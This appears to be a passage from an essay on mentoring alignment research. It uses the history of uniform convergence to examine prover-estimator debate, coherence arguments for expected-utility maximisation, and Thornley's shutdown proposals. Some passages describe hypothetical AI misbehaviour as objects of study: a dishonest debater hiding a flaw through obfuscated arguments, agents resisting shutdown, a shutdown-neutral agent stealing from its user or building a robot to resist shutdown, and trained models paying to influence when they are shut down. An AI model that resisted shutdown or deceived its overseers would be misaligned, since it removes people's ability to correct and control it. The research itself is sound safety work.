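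According to Currie, Abel instead recommended stating theorems in analysis only for functions that can be written as power series (sums of multiples of 1, x, x², x³ and so on). This avoids the counterexample, but it also excludes many functions for which Cauchy's theorem is true, and no step of Cauchy's argument uses powers of x. On Lakatos's account, Philipp Ludwig von Seidel found the missing condition in 1847 by going back to the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Lakatos as crediting Seidel with the idea that a proof can be respectable without being flawless.

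### Who found uniform convergence?

Historians have disputed most of this story, including Cauchy's part. Cauchy said nothing about the theorem for decades, then published a new version in 1853. He discussed an example much like Abel's, without naming Abel, and explained why it was not a counterexample to the new version. This version required the series to converge "always", which many historians take to mean uniform convergence. *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (2012) objects that the textbook definition needs two variables, the point x and the number of terms n, while Cauchy's condition mentions only x.

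Katz and Katz (2011), in *Cauchy's continuum*, think that Cauchy's number line contained infinitesimals, numbers smaller than any ordinary fraction but not zero. If so, he used "always" to mean that the series must converge at those points too, including the infinitesimal that 1/n generates as n grows without limit. *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) defends this reading on the grounds that Cauchy's text uses infinitesimals prominently and lacks the nested "for every … there is …" of the modern definition.

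The two readings are mathematically closer than the quarrel suggests. If t is the distance back from π, Abel's series becomes sin t + ½ sin 2t + ⅓ sin 3t + …. At t = 1/n, the sum of the first n terms approaches about 0.95 as n grows, while the full sum approaches about 1.57, so the gap between them approaches about 0.62 instead of zero. Someone who thinks in infinitesimals will say that the series fails to converge at a point infinitely close to π, and a modern analyst will say that no single number of terms makes the error small at every point. Abraham Robinson, the logician who gave infinitesimals a rigorous foundation, proved that the two conditions are equivalent.

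Lakatos eventually defended the 1821 version, which is harder to justify. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) reports that even Robinson took the 1821 theorem to require convergence only at ordinary points, which makes it false as stated. *Controversies in the foundations of analysis* (2016) shows that Detlef Laugwitz, another mathematician sympathetic to infinitesimals, also accepted that the first version was wrong and that Cauchy had recognised this. Historians still argue about whether Cauchy changed his condition in 1853 or only clarified it.

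George Stokes published a closely related condition at about the same time as Seidel, and many people regard Karl Weierstrass as the inventor of the modern concept of uniform convergence. Viertel (2020), in *The development of the concept of uniform convergence in Karl Weierstrass's lectures*, treats Weierstrass's teaching in Berlin as a development independent of Cauchy, Seidel and Stokes. Weierstrass was building a rigorous theory of analytic and elliptic functions. If Viertel is right, the concept could arise without anybody reading Cauchy's proof to find a guilty lemma.

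### How much of mathematics fits the pattern

The logician Solomon Feferman objected that Lakatos's pattern of proof, counterexample and improved concept covers only part of mathematics. The philosopher Brendan Larvor makes a similar complaint in *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?*. He reports that people who looked for more cases found that refutations are rare in the history of mathematics and almost non-existent in the twentieth century. He also reports a common criticism of the polyhedron story, that no other theorem developed in quite that way. Lakatos could reply that he also counted "heuristic" counterexamples, which are consistent with a theorem but show that it is less general or less explanatory than it should be. However, if any shortcoming counts as a counterexample, finding the pattern is no longer very surprising.

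Lakatos says that mathematicians discovered the method only in the 1840s but, as Currie points out, he never explains how Archimedes, Euler and Gauss got their results without it.

Pimm, Beisiegel and Meglis (2008) observe in *Would the Real Lakatos Please Stand Up* that Lakatos described his book as a study of mathematical methodology, and that writers on school mathematics then spent thirty years adapting it for the classroom. Using it to supervise alignment researchers is a similar adaptation. A mentee whose project never meets a counterexample may still be doing normal mathematics.

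Larvor still agrees with Lakatos about how concepts and theorems depend on each other. A concept can have a counterexample only once it appears in a conjecture or a proof, and trying to prove a theorem gives people a reason to change the concept in one direction rather than another. This part of the account does not depend on who thought of uniform convergence first. Anyone can reread the three-part estimate and see that it needs one N for a whole neighbourhood of points.

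### Stability in AI debate

A recent definition in alignment theory, from research on debate, came out of a proof. Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a human judges the argument. In the recursive form, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the remaining question is easy enough for the human to judge.

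*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described a serious weakness that had appeared in debates between people, called the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can split a claim so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime. But the dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. To pick out the false subclaim, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

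*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the second debater's job. The prover, Alice, splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only says how probable each one is. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains a reward in proportion to Bob's error if she has the direction right, and loses by the same rule if she has it wrong. The subclaim she picked becomes the next topic, and in the last round the human decides.

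Suppose Alice lies about a claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true. Exactly one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice says that one of these estimates is too low, she will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 each time, and wrong one time in ten and lose 0.9. On average she gains nothing, and saying "too high" does no better. Bob has beaten the argument without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this, called soundness. For any strategy of Alice's, Bob has estimates that she cannot tell from the truth, and he needs only modestly more computation than she does. (The cost does grow exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so that number has to stay small.)

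Completeness requires that an honest Alice be able to win, and Bob's estimates can make this difficult. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Bob is lying. He says the main claim is certainly false because exactly one subclaim is false, though he doesn't know which. He again gives each subclaim 90%, so his estimates are consistent with each other. His estimate for the main claim is wrong by 100 percentage points, but his estimate for each subclaim is off by only ten, and Alice can challenge only one of them. A proof of completeness therefore needs some limit on how much small errors in the subclaim estimates can change the estimate for the main claim.

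Under the current definition, an argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its subclaims can change the probability of the main claim by at most ρε. Suppose an argument has ten subclaims. If all of them have to be true, ρ is 10. If the main claim needs only a majority of them, at least five have to fail together to overturn it, so ρ is 2.

Suppose ρ is 2 and Bob's estimate for the main claim is off by 40 points. If his estimates for the subclaims are consistent with it, at least one of them must be off by 20 points or more, and Alice picks that one. If they are inconsistent with it, she immediately receives a reward for the inconsistency. The stakes double each round, so a 20-point error in the next round carries the same penalty as a 40-point error in this one. Bob therefore can't reduce his penalty by spreading the error across subclaims, and in the last round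 the human judges his estimate.

The stakes have to rise faster in less stable arguments. If the final round is worth 1, the proof guarantees an honest Alice at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels. An argument with a million smallest parts needs six levels if each claim splits into ten subclaims. Her guaranteed reward is then 1/128 if every level is a majority vote, but one ten-millionth if every subclaim has to be true, which would be almost useless for training an AI system.

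Barnes had already discussed the need for something like stability in 2020, but the proof required an exact definition, and the first one was wrong. The 2025 version measured errors in conditional probabilities, meaning Bob's estimate for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. According to the July 2026 revision, this caused an error in the main theorem, so the revision uses the unconditional (marginal) probability of each subclaim instead.

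The majority vote shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Bob announces a 99% chance that all ten are true and a 1% chance that all ten are false. His probability for each subclaim on its own is 99%, which is one point off. But his probability for the second subclaim, given that the first is false, is zero, which is 100 points off. The old definition covered only estimates that stay close to the truth after every possible run of earlier answers, so it excluded this strategy, even though the bad case comes up in only one debate in a hundred. Bob's strategy overturns the majority one time in a hundred, whereas the chance is about 25 in a billion if every conditional estimate is within one point of the truth.

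The paper's acknowledgements thank Lean, a program that checks proofs, for refusing to accept Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. A good deal of the work evidently went into finding where the argument failed, but the published paper still contained the faulty definition.

The proof cannot show whether real arguments are stable. Some clearly are, at least roughly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention scientific meta-analyses, where researchers often leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes, and computer code with so many tests that no single one matters much. They also show how to create stability by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence for each human judgement. But the debate cannot check that the evidence is independent. If ten studies share the same mistake, a vote among them will be stable but wrong. Stability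 alone affects only whether an honest prover can win, whereas falsely assuming independence could make the system unsafe.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account for other alignment researchers, leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but replied that the definition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She doesn't think the protocol solves the examples she and Christiano started with. She allows that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed that the question needs experiments and said most of those done since 2020 were too weak to detect the problem.

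Barnes objected to the 2025 definition. The revised definition allows step-by-step arguments but assigns them a large ρ and therefore a tiny reward, which has much the same effect in training as excluding them. Stability seems a fair description of a case built from many pieces of evidence but a poor one of a chain of deductions, such as the proof that stability makes debate work.

### Testing a new definition

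A mentee who has just repaired a theorem often brings a new term for the condition that repaired it. The first check is the same as for a hidden lemma, which is to remove part of the definition and see whether any step of the proof fails.

Uniform convergence is a surprisingly poor fit for Cauchy's proof because it assumes more than the proof needs. Whether a sum is continuous at x depends only on the points near x, so the proof doesn't need an N that works everywhere. It doesn't need all the later values of n either, since the three-part estimate uses just one. For example, the powers of x don't converge uniformly on the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, yet their limit there is 0, which is continuous. Near any particular x below 1, a single N is enough. A mentee whom a mentor pressed on this point could find a weaker condition and a stronger theorem. They might also find that the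 unneeded part of the definition was only there because of the example they had in mind.

It also helps to check whether the definition covers the cases that made the mentee want the theorem. A mentor can ask for a list of these cases before looking at the definition, because the awkward ones are easy to forget afterwards. Abel's restriction to power series fails this check, because analysts at the time also cared about series of sines and cosines. Stability passes for arguments from accumulated evidence but does poorly on long deductions, which are among the arguments people most want AI systems to make.

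Lakatos's appendix suggests also checking whether the new concept appears in the proofs of other theorems. If it appears in several, it is probably important. Uniform convergence does, for example in the proof that the area under a limit of functions is the limit of the areas. Without uniform convergence, this can fail. Suppose the graph of the nth function is a triangle with its base from 0 to 1/n and a height of 2n, and the function is 0 elsewhere. Each triangle has an area of 1, but at any fixed point the functions are eventually 0, so the limit is 0 everywhere and the area under it is 0. Uniform convergence rules this out, because once a function is within ε of the limit everywhere on the interval, the areas differ by at most ε times the interval's length. This argument needs closeness across the whole interval at once, which is a good reason to keep the part of the definition that Cauchy's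 theorem doesn't need.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that the revised stability condition matches an existing measure called fractional block sensitivity. This measure is used to study functions with yes-or-no inputs, and roughly counts the separate groups of inputs that could each change the answer if flipped. Mathematicians had defined it for other purposes, so the match is some evidence that the condition is more than a patch for one theorem. The 2025 definition had no such match. If a mentor had asked for a second use at that stage, somebody might have examined the definition more closely.

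A junior researcher may not find a second proof for months. Until then, it is reasonable to write the condition out in full in the theorem and wait to name it, because people tend to question a definition less once it has a name.

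## Goals: the step from "cannot be exploited" to "maximises expected utility"

Writers on AI risk often treat an agent with a goal as one that maximises expected utility. Such an agent gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Coherence arguments try to derive this description instead of assuming it. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* (Bales 2023) sets out the reasoning, which goes back to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to this reasoning, an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. A very capable agent won't do that, so it will behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Many writers then infer that it will gather resources and resist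 shutdown.

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that nobody has proved the opening step. He found that several of the theorems people cite for it do not involve dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" results do, but they constrain an agent's beliefs and not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem also does, but it assumes that the agent can rank its options.

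### The four axioms

The usual starting point is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent's choices fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

| Axiom | What it requires | An agent that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Prefers neither law nor music as a career, and a small pay rise in either changes nothing |
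| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple |
| Independence | If X is better than Y, a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, other things equal | Prefers an apple to a banana, but "banana if heads, cherry if tails" to "apple if heads, cherry if tails" |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, some mix of X and Z is better than Y and some mix is worse | Would like a penny, but refuses any chance of death, however tiny, to get one |

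Proving the coherence claim requires showing that an agent that breaks any of these conditions can end up with a loss it could have avoided. Philosophers call a series of trades that produces such a loss a money pump.

Transitivity looks easy to justify, because a trader could lead the agent around the ring of fruit, charging a penny for each swap. But an agent that foresees the whole series might refuse to start, so *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses a version that works on agents with foresight. Suppose the agent has an apple. The trader first offers to swap it for a slightly bruised apple, which the agent likes less than the good apple but more than a banana. If the agent refuses, the trader offers a banana, and if it refuses that, a cherry. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would swap the apple for the cherry. At the middle offer, it is therefore choosing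 between the banana and the cherry, and would take the banana. That makes the first offer a choice between the bruised apple and the banana. The agent takes the bruised apple, though it could have kept the good one by refusing every offer.

A similar trick exploits an agent that violates Independence. The agent in the table holds the ticket "banana if heads, cherry if tails". It knows that if the coin lands heads, a trader will offer an apple for the banana, and that it will accept. So it effectively holds the apple ticket, which it likes less. It will therefore pay a penny now to cancel the offer, even though it could have kept both the ticket and the penny by turning down the apple.

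The continuity axiom is harder to defend with a money pump. Someone who would never risk death for a penny violates it, but they miss some pennies without suffering a sure loss. Gustafsson has only an "almost" money pump for it.

The two arguments that work both assume Completeness, as Thornley points out. An agent can violate Transitivity without a ring of preferences if it prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the cherry but has no preference between the apple and the cherry. Nothing then compels it to trade all the way round. It can also violate Independence by having no preference between the two tickets, in which case it has no reason to pay the penny. Thornley thinks Omohundro's original derivation went wrong by ignoring Completeness and so treating the absence of rings as transitivity.

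### Why completeness resists

Completeness can seem to need no argument, because the agent has to choose something, and if it sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other, it appears to be indifferent between them.

But there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot has a dollar added to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may be unable to say which they prefer, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. Thornley and Gustafsson call this second case a preferential gap. Completeness rules out preferential gaps but allows indifference.

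The dollar test needs a further assumption to show that preferences are incomplete, because a person who is indifferent between egg and album, and also between album and egg-plus-dollar, has complete preferences but violates Transitivity. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out exactly which rationality conditions such a test requires. A mentee who uses the test to show that an agent's preferences have a gap should say which of these conditions they are assuming.

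The money pump for completeness, which Gustafsson credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, uses three options: the egg with a dollar (A+), the egg alone (A), and the album (B). The agent prefers A+ to A but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A+. A trader offers B in exchange, and since the agent doesn't prefer A+ to B, it may accept. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again. It now has the egg without the dollar, when it could have kept both.

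This pump resembles the one for the ring of fruit, except that the agent's preferences permit each swap without requiring it. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing, and the agent can escape it by declining either trade.

Thornley proposes a policy that guarantees the agent avoids exploitation: it never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A+ for B will then refuse A. Refusing A doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between A and B.

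The policy provably never forces the agent to take something it likes less, even in a longer series of trades, if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance, and can reason backwards. Suppose the agent turns down X in order to choose between Y and Z. The policy can do so only if it bars the agent's favourite of the two. Say the agent prefers Y to Z, but the policy bars Y because Y is worse than X. Then Z is also worse than X, so an agent that could see this coming would have kept X. If the agent doesn't know the offers, it may still lose the dollar, but one can blame its ignorance rather than its preferences.

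The policy leaves the agent's preferences incomplete, even though an agent that has given up A+ reliably chooses B over A. If somebody offers it A or B with no history, it may take either, and adding a dollar to A doesn't change that. A ranking of A and B would give the same choice every time, but this agent's choice depends on what it has already turned down.

Gustafsson thinks this dependence on the past is irrational. One can also try to make the pump forcing by adding a principle of precaution, under which an agent should avoid reaching a later choice that could leave it worse off but not better off. The obvious reply is that the agent controls the later choice and can choose well.

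Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that the charge of irrationality matters little for AI, because an engineer needs to know only whether a machine can make a plan and stick to it, and it can. That seems right. Gustafsson's argument also requires only one possible situation in which the preferences lead to a loss, since he thinks rationality shouldn't depend on luck. But predicting what a real AI system will be like requires some reason to think that training or experience will push it towards complete preferences.

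The title of Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems* annoyed some readers. One commented that you might as well say there are no voting impossibility theorems, because Arrow's theorem has assumptions that nobody has proved to hold everywhere. Thornley replied that he took his definition of "coherence theorem" from earlier writers, whose statements contain no such conditions. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, makes the disputed claim more precise and proves it false in general. So completeness was a hidden lemma of the original argument. Once it is stated, the claim becomes that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility if it avoids dominated strategies, which is close to the Complete Class Theorem and much less surprising.

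### Committees that sign contracts

The gap was known before 2023. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, noticed that a market of traders, each with its own utility function, can be impossible to exploit even though the market as a whole has incomplete preferences and does not maximise any utility function. He suggests modelling any such system as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto a trade.

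Each committee member is a list of the options in which every preferred option comes after those it beats. An option's position in the list is its utility for that member. If the system has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom pizza, one member can rank pepperoni higher and another can rank mushroom higher. If the committee has a mushroom pizza and somebody offers pepperoni, the member that ranks mushroom higher objects, and the committee keeps the mushroom pizza.

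Here "no preference" means sticking with the current option, whereas Thornley uses the phrase for an agent that picks at random. The difference affects the egg example, because a committee that starts with A+ never swaps it for B and doesn't need a policy to protect it.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, then argue against the committee, because its members would do better to make contracts with each other, which would complete the committee's preferences. As an invented example, suppose half of the trades on offer give one member 3 units of utility and take 1 from the other, and the rest do the reverse. With vetoes, the committee refuses every trade and gains nothing. If the members agree in advance to accept all of them, each gains an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 unit per trade. The committee then acts like a single agent that maximises the sum of their utilities.

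If this is right, incomplete preferences are stable only when contracts are too costly. But the argument relies on more than avoiding exploitation. The committee prefers neither kind of trade to doing nothing, since a member objects each time. Yet it prefers a coin toss between the two to doing nothing. This violates Negative Dominance, a principle that Lederman (2023) finds plausible in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. The principle forbids preferring one lottery to another unless some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lederman proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence. He suggests giving up Independence. An agent that did so and kept Negative Dominance would refuse the contract.

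It is debatable whether refusing the contract is a dominated strategy. Each member has a lower expected utility without it, but the committee doesn't end up with an outcome it ranks below one it could have had for sure. A mentee trying to prove that capable agents complete their preferences therefore has to say whether "worse off" refers to outcomes or to lotteries.

Another argument for completeness does not rely on exploitation. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) shows that Negative Dominance, together with a principle about what is good for individuals, conflicts with several forms of incompleteness in value. The argument concerns which outcomes are better rather than what an agent will choose, and one can resist it by rejecting either principle.

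### What the failed step shows about "goal"

A mentee who attempts the coherence proof may be thinking of an agent that wants to make paperclips. Every outcome contains some number of paperclips, so any two outcomes can be compared, and completeness never comes up.

The picture of an agent as an expected utility maximiser combines two ideas. The first is that the agent reliably prefers some outcomes to others and works towards them. The second is that it has an exchange rate between the things it values, so that enough of one always makes up for losing another. Avoiding exploitation gives an agent some reason to keep its preferences consistent, since cyclic preferences would make it exploitable, but no reason to have an exchange rate between all the things it values. An agent could be good at making paperclips and protecting its user's health without having any rate at which it would trade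 one for the other.

A mentor can use the dollar test to find out which idea the mentee has in mind: "Your agent took the album. Would it still have taken the album if the egg came with a dollar? What about a million?" If the mentee answers that every agent must switch at some price, they are assuming an exchange rate and can now try to argue for it. If they answer that it depends on the agent, they can no longer treat "has a goal" and "has a utility function" as the same condition.

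This matters for claims about shutdown, because an agent that resists shutdown must prefer longer runs to shorter ones. An agent can want more paperclips in any given period without having that preference.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley's shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates one of Thornley's theorems about it. Suppose the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can lower the chance to 10% by interfering, or raise it to 90% by reaching for the button. It will interfere if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and reach for the button if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

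The proof makes six assumptions. The agent's preferences don't depend on which other options are available, and they are transitive. The agent prefers a higher chance of something better. If it is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it. It plans by predicting its own later choices. It cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

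This does not apply to an agent that has no preference between the pressed and unpressed lotteries. Thornley summarises further theorems showing that such agents are rare if preferences are complete. Suppose an agent is indifferent between making five paperclips before an early shutdown and eight before a late one. If the longer run would yield nine instead, it prefers to keep running. If the shorter run would yield six instead, it prefers to shut down early. It leaves the button alone only when the two options are exactly tied, which hardly ever happens.

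In an earlier post, *The shutdown problem*, Thornley uses a theorem of this kind to look for a solution. If the theorem's conclusion is unwelcome, an engineer can try to build an agent for which one of the premises is false. Thornley chose completeness as the premise to make false, which coherence arguments had failed to establish.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, a condition he calls POST. A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life, from start to shutdown. In his usage, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. For example, an agent that satisfies POST could prefer a life with more paperclips to an equally long life with fewer,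 but it would have no preference between a long life and a short one, however many paperclips each contained.

Thornley argues that in the real world such an agent never chooses a length outright, so it would not simply toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown. Any action leaves some chance of early shutdown and some chance of late shutdown, and the agent can only shift probability between the two. He adds the principle that a competent agent with no preference between lengths won't give up anything to make one of them more likely. Similarly, if you don't mind which flavour of ice cream you get, you won't bribe the shopkeeper to rig the wheel that picks it.

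In his example, a badly aligned agent cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but probably buys it more time.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 (90% chance) | 0 (10% chance) |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips chooses by the bottom row, so it resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length, and it allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip in both cases.

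Sometimes one option is better for a short life and the other for a long one. With a few more assumptions, Thornley proves that the agent will then add up the expected utilities for each length, ignoring how likely each length is. The agent can still invest. Suppose it can either earn $1 now, or earn nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Over the two possible lengths, taking the dollar gives 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

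This rule ranks every pair of lotteries that assign positive probability to the same finite set of lengths. If real choices are always between such lotteries, as Thornley argues, the agent's preferences are complete over all the options it will ever face. The agent ignores the chance of shutdown because its preferences are incomplete over other lotteries.

The argument also requires resisting shutdown to have some downside by the agent's own standards. Thornley thinks it almost always does, since it takes time and energy. One exception is an agent that happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the off button, and he recommends having several buttons to guard against this.

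Ignoring the chance of shutdown makes the agent reckless. Suppose it can earn its user $1 by honest work or $2 by theft, and either way will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. The probability of shutdown is 99% after theft and 1% after work. The user can therefore expect about $100 from work and $3 from theft. But theft earns a dollar more than work whether or not the agent is shut down, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

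The agent may also try to "manage the news". Before a coin toss, it might build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the coin lands a certain way. If the robot makes a long life more likely when a long life is profitable, the average long life looks better, even though no particular one has improved. For related reasons, the agent violates Independence, the axiom that Lederman suggests giving up. Thornley argues that building such a robot usually takes too many resources to be worthwhile, and that the agent would pick the method that uses the fewest resources, which people would probably notice.

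### Training such agents

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried to train simple agents this way. The agents collect coins in a small grid, where they can press a button to delay shutdown. An agent plays many rounds without remembering earlier ones. In round i, it receives

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

for a coin of value c. Here m is the most it could have collected in a life of that length, a is how often it has already chosen that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a number below 1. If λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the short life in both of the first two rounds, the multiplier in the third is 0.9 for another short life and about 1.11 for a long one. Variety pays, but an agent without memory can't take turns, so it does best to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

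Those agents trained on one grid, whereas Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Their "neutrality" score measures how randomly an agent chooses between lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and an 80:20 split scores about 0.72. The two kinds of network scored 0.75 and 0.77, and a language model that chose from written descriptions of grids scored 0.96. "Usefulness" is the share of available coins that an agent collects, given the length it chose. The networks scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, 11% and 18% higher than networks with ordinary training. Cullen and colleagues suspect that randomising keeps the networks from memorising the training grids.

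A later test came closer to the behaviour that matters by letting language models pay to influence when shutdown happens, a choice they had not met in training. According to the team's summary of *Towards shutdownable agents*, the average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. On Thornley's theory it should be zero. The training clearly carried over to a new kind of choice, but these models don't yet satisfy the conditions of his proof.

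Thorstad objects to how much the trained agent gives up. Even if pressing the delay button would let it collect a thousand times more coins, it still picks the short life half of the time. It nevertheless gets the maximum score for usefulness, because each life is compared only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues admit that total coins collected would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "useful".

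Thorstad compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay tax because they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley's answer to this kind of comparison is that the tax-dodger makes a mistake because they prefer paying and staying free to keeping the money in jail, whereas his agent has no preference between a long life and a short one. This clears the agent of irrationality, but its user does have such a preference, and loses about $97 as a result in the example of theft and honest work.

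Thorstad also thinks Thornley gave up the wrong premise, and would instead question the assumption that the agent doesn't care about interfering with the button as such. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about what people want may prefer to keep running and still shut down on request, because ignoring a request is different from acting when nobody has asked. A request is also evidence that carrying on will end badly. Thornley doubts that training can reliably produce an aversion to resisting shutdown, and offers his proposal as a backup in case that training fails.

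## Agents: why a proof-based agent takes five dollars instead of ten

To pick the action with the highest expected utility, an agent must work out what each action would lead to, including those it won't take. The axioms behind expected utility take these outcomes as given and concern only how the agent ranks them. Working them out is unexpectedly hard for an agent that can read its own program.

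The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses to introduce agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. A mentee who tries to prove that it takes the ten will expect a short proof.

### The agent and its world

The world is a program U that runs the agent's program A and pays out the bill that A names, so U = 10 if A = 10, and U = 5 if A = 5. The agent has the text of both programs. (A trick called quining lets a program refer to its own text.) It spends a long but limited time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

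(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

where the arrow means "if … then …" and x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes 5. If it finds none, it takes 10. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs and about proofs.

The mentee might argue as follows. The agent takes 5 only if it finds a proof that 5 pays more than 10. Arithmetic proves only true things, and 5 doesn't pay more than 10. So there is no such proof, and the agent takes 10.

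The conclusion is false. If the search is long enough, the agent takes 5.

### How the wrong answer becomes true

Let P be the sentence "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0". Suppose the agent finds a proof of P. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes 5. The first half of P is then true because the agent took 5 and got 5. The second half is also true because the agent doesn't take 10, and in formal logic an "if … then …" sentence is true whenever its first part is false.

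| Sentence | When the agent takes 10 | When the agent takes 5 |
|---|---|---|
| If I take 5, I get 5 | True | True |
| If I take 10, I get 10 | True | True |
| If I take 10, I get 0 | False | True |
| If I take 5, I get 0 | True | False |

The agent can also prove "if I take 10, I get 10" by reading the world's program. This doesn't contradict P, because the two sentences together imply only that the agent doesn't take 10, which is true.

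So a proof of P would make P true, but that does not yet show that a proof exists. The missing piece is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. With □P for "P is provable", this is

□(□P → P) → □P.

An essay in Inference explains why the result is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so "if P is provable, then P" is true for every sentence P. Yet the system can prove this statement only when it can also prove P itself.

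The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof and so prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable. By assumption, the system can also prove "if P is provable, then P". It can therefore prove "if L is provable, then P". This sentence is L, so L is provable, and so is P.

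To apply Löb's theorem to the agent, we need "if P is provable, then P", which we can establish by reading the two programs. If P has a proof, the agent will find it (or another proof that favours 5) and take 5, which makes P true. This reasoning can be carried out in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem P is provable there. The agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars. Because the search has a time limit, the full argument needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which is why the search has to be long enough.

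Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They use "spurious counterfactual" more generally for a mistaken judgment that keeps an agent from taking an action. Because the agent doesn't take the action, it never sees evidence against the judgment, and further thought doesn't help.

They admit that their program is slightly rigged, since finding a proof can only lead it to take the five. A fairer agent would accept any proof about the payoffs and take whichever bill looks better. If it looked at short proofs first, it would take the ten, because the genuine proofs are very short. But Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, points out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) that this is fragile. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is the family of proposals these agents belong to.) If the world runs a long, pointless computation before paying out the ten, the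 genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes. If that computation ended in a payout of zero instead, the agent might take the five for a spurious reason and be right, so a correct choice doesn't show that the reasoning was sound.

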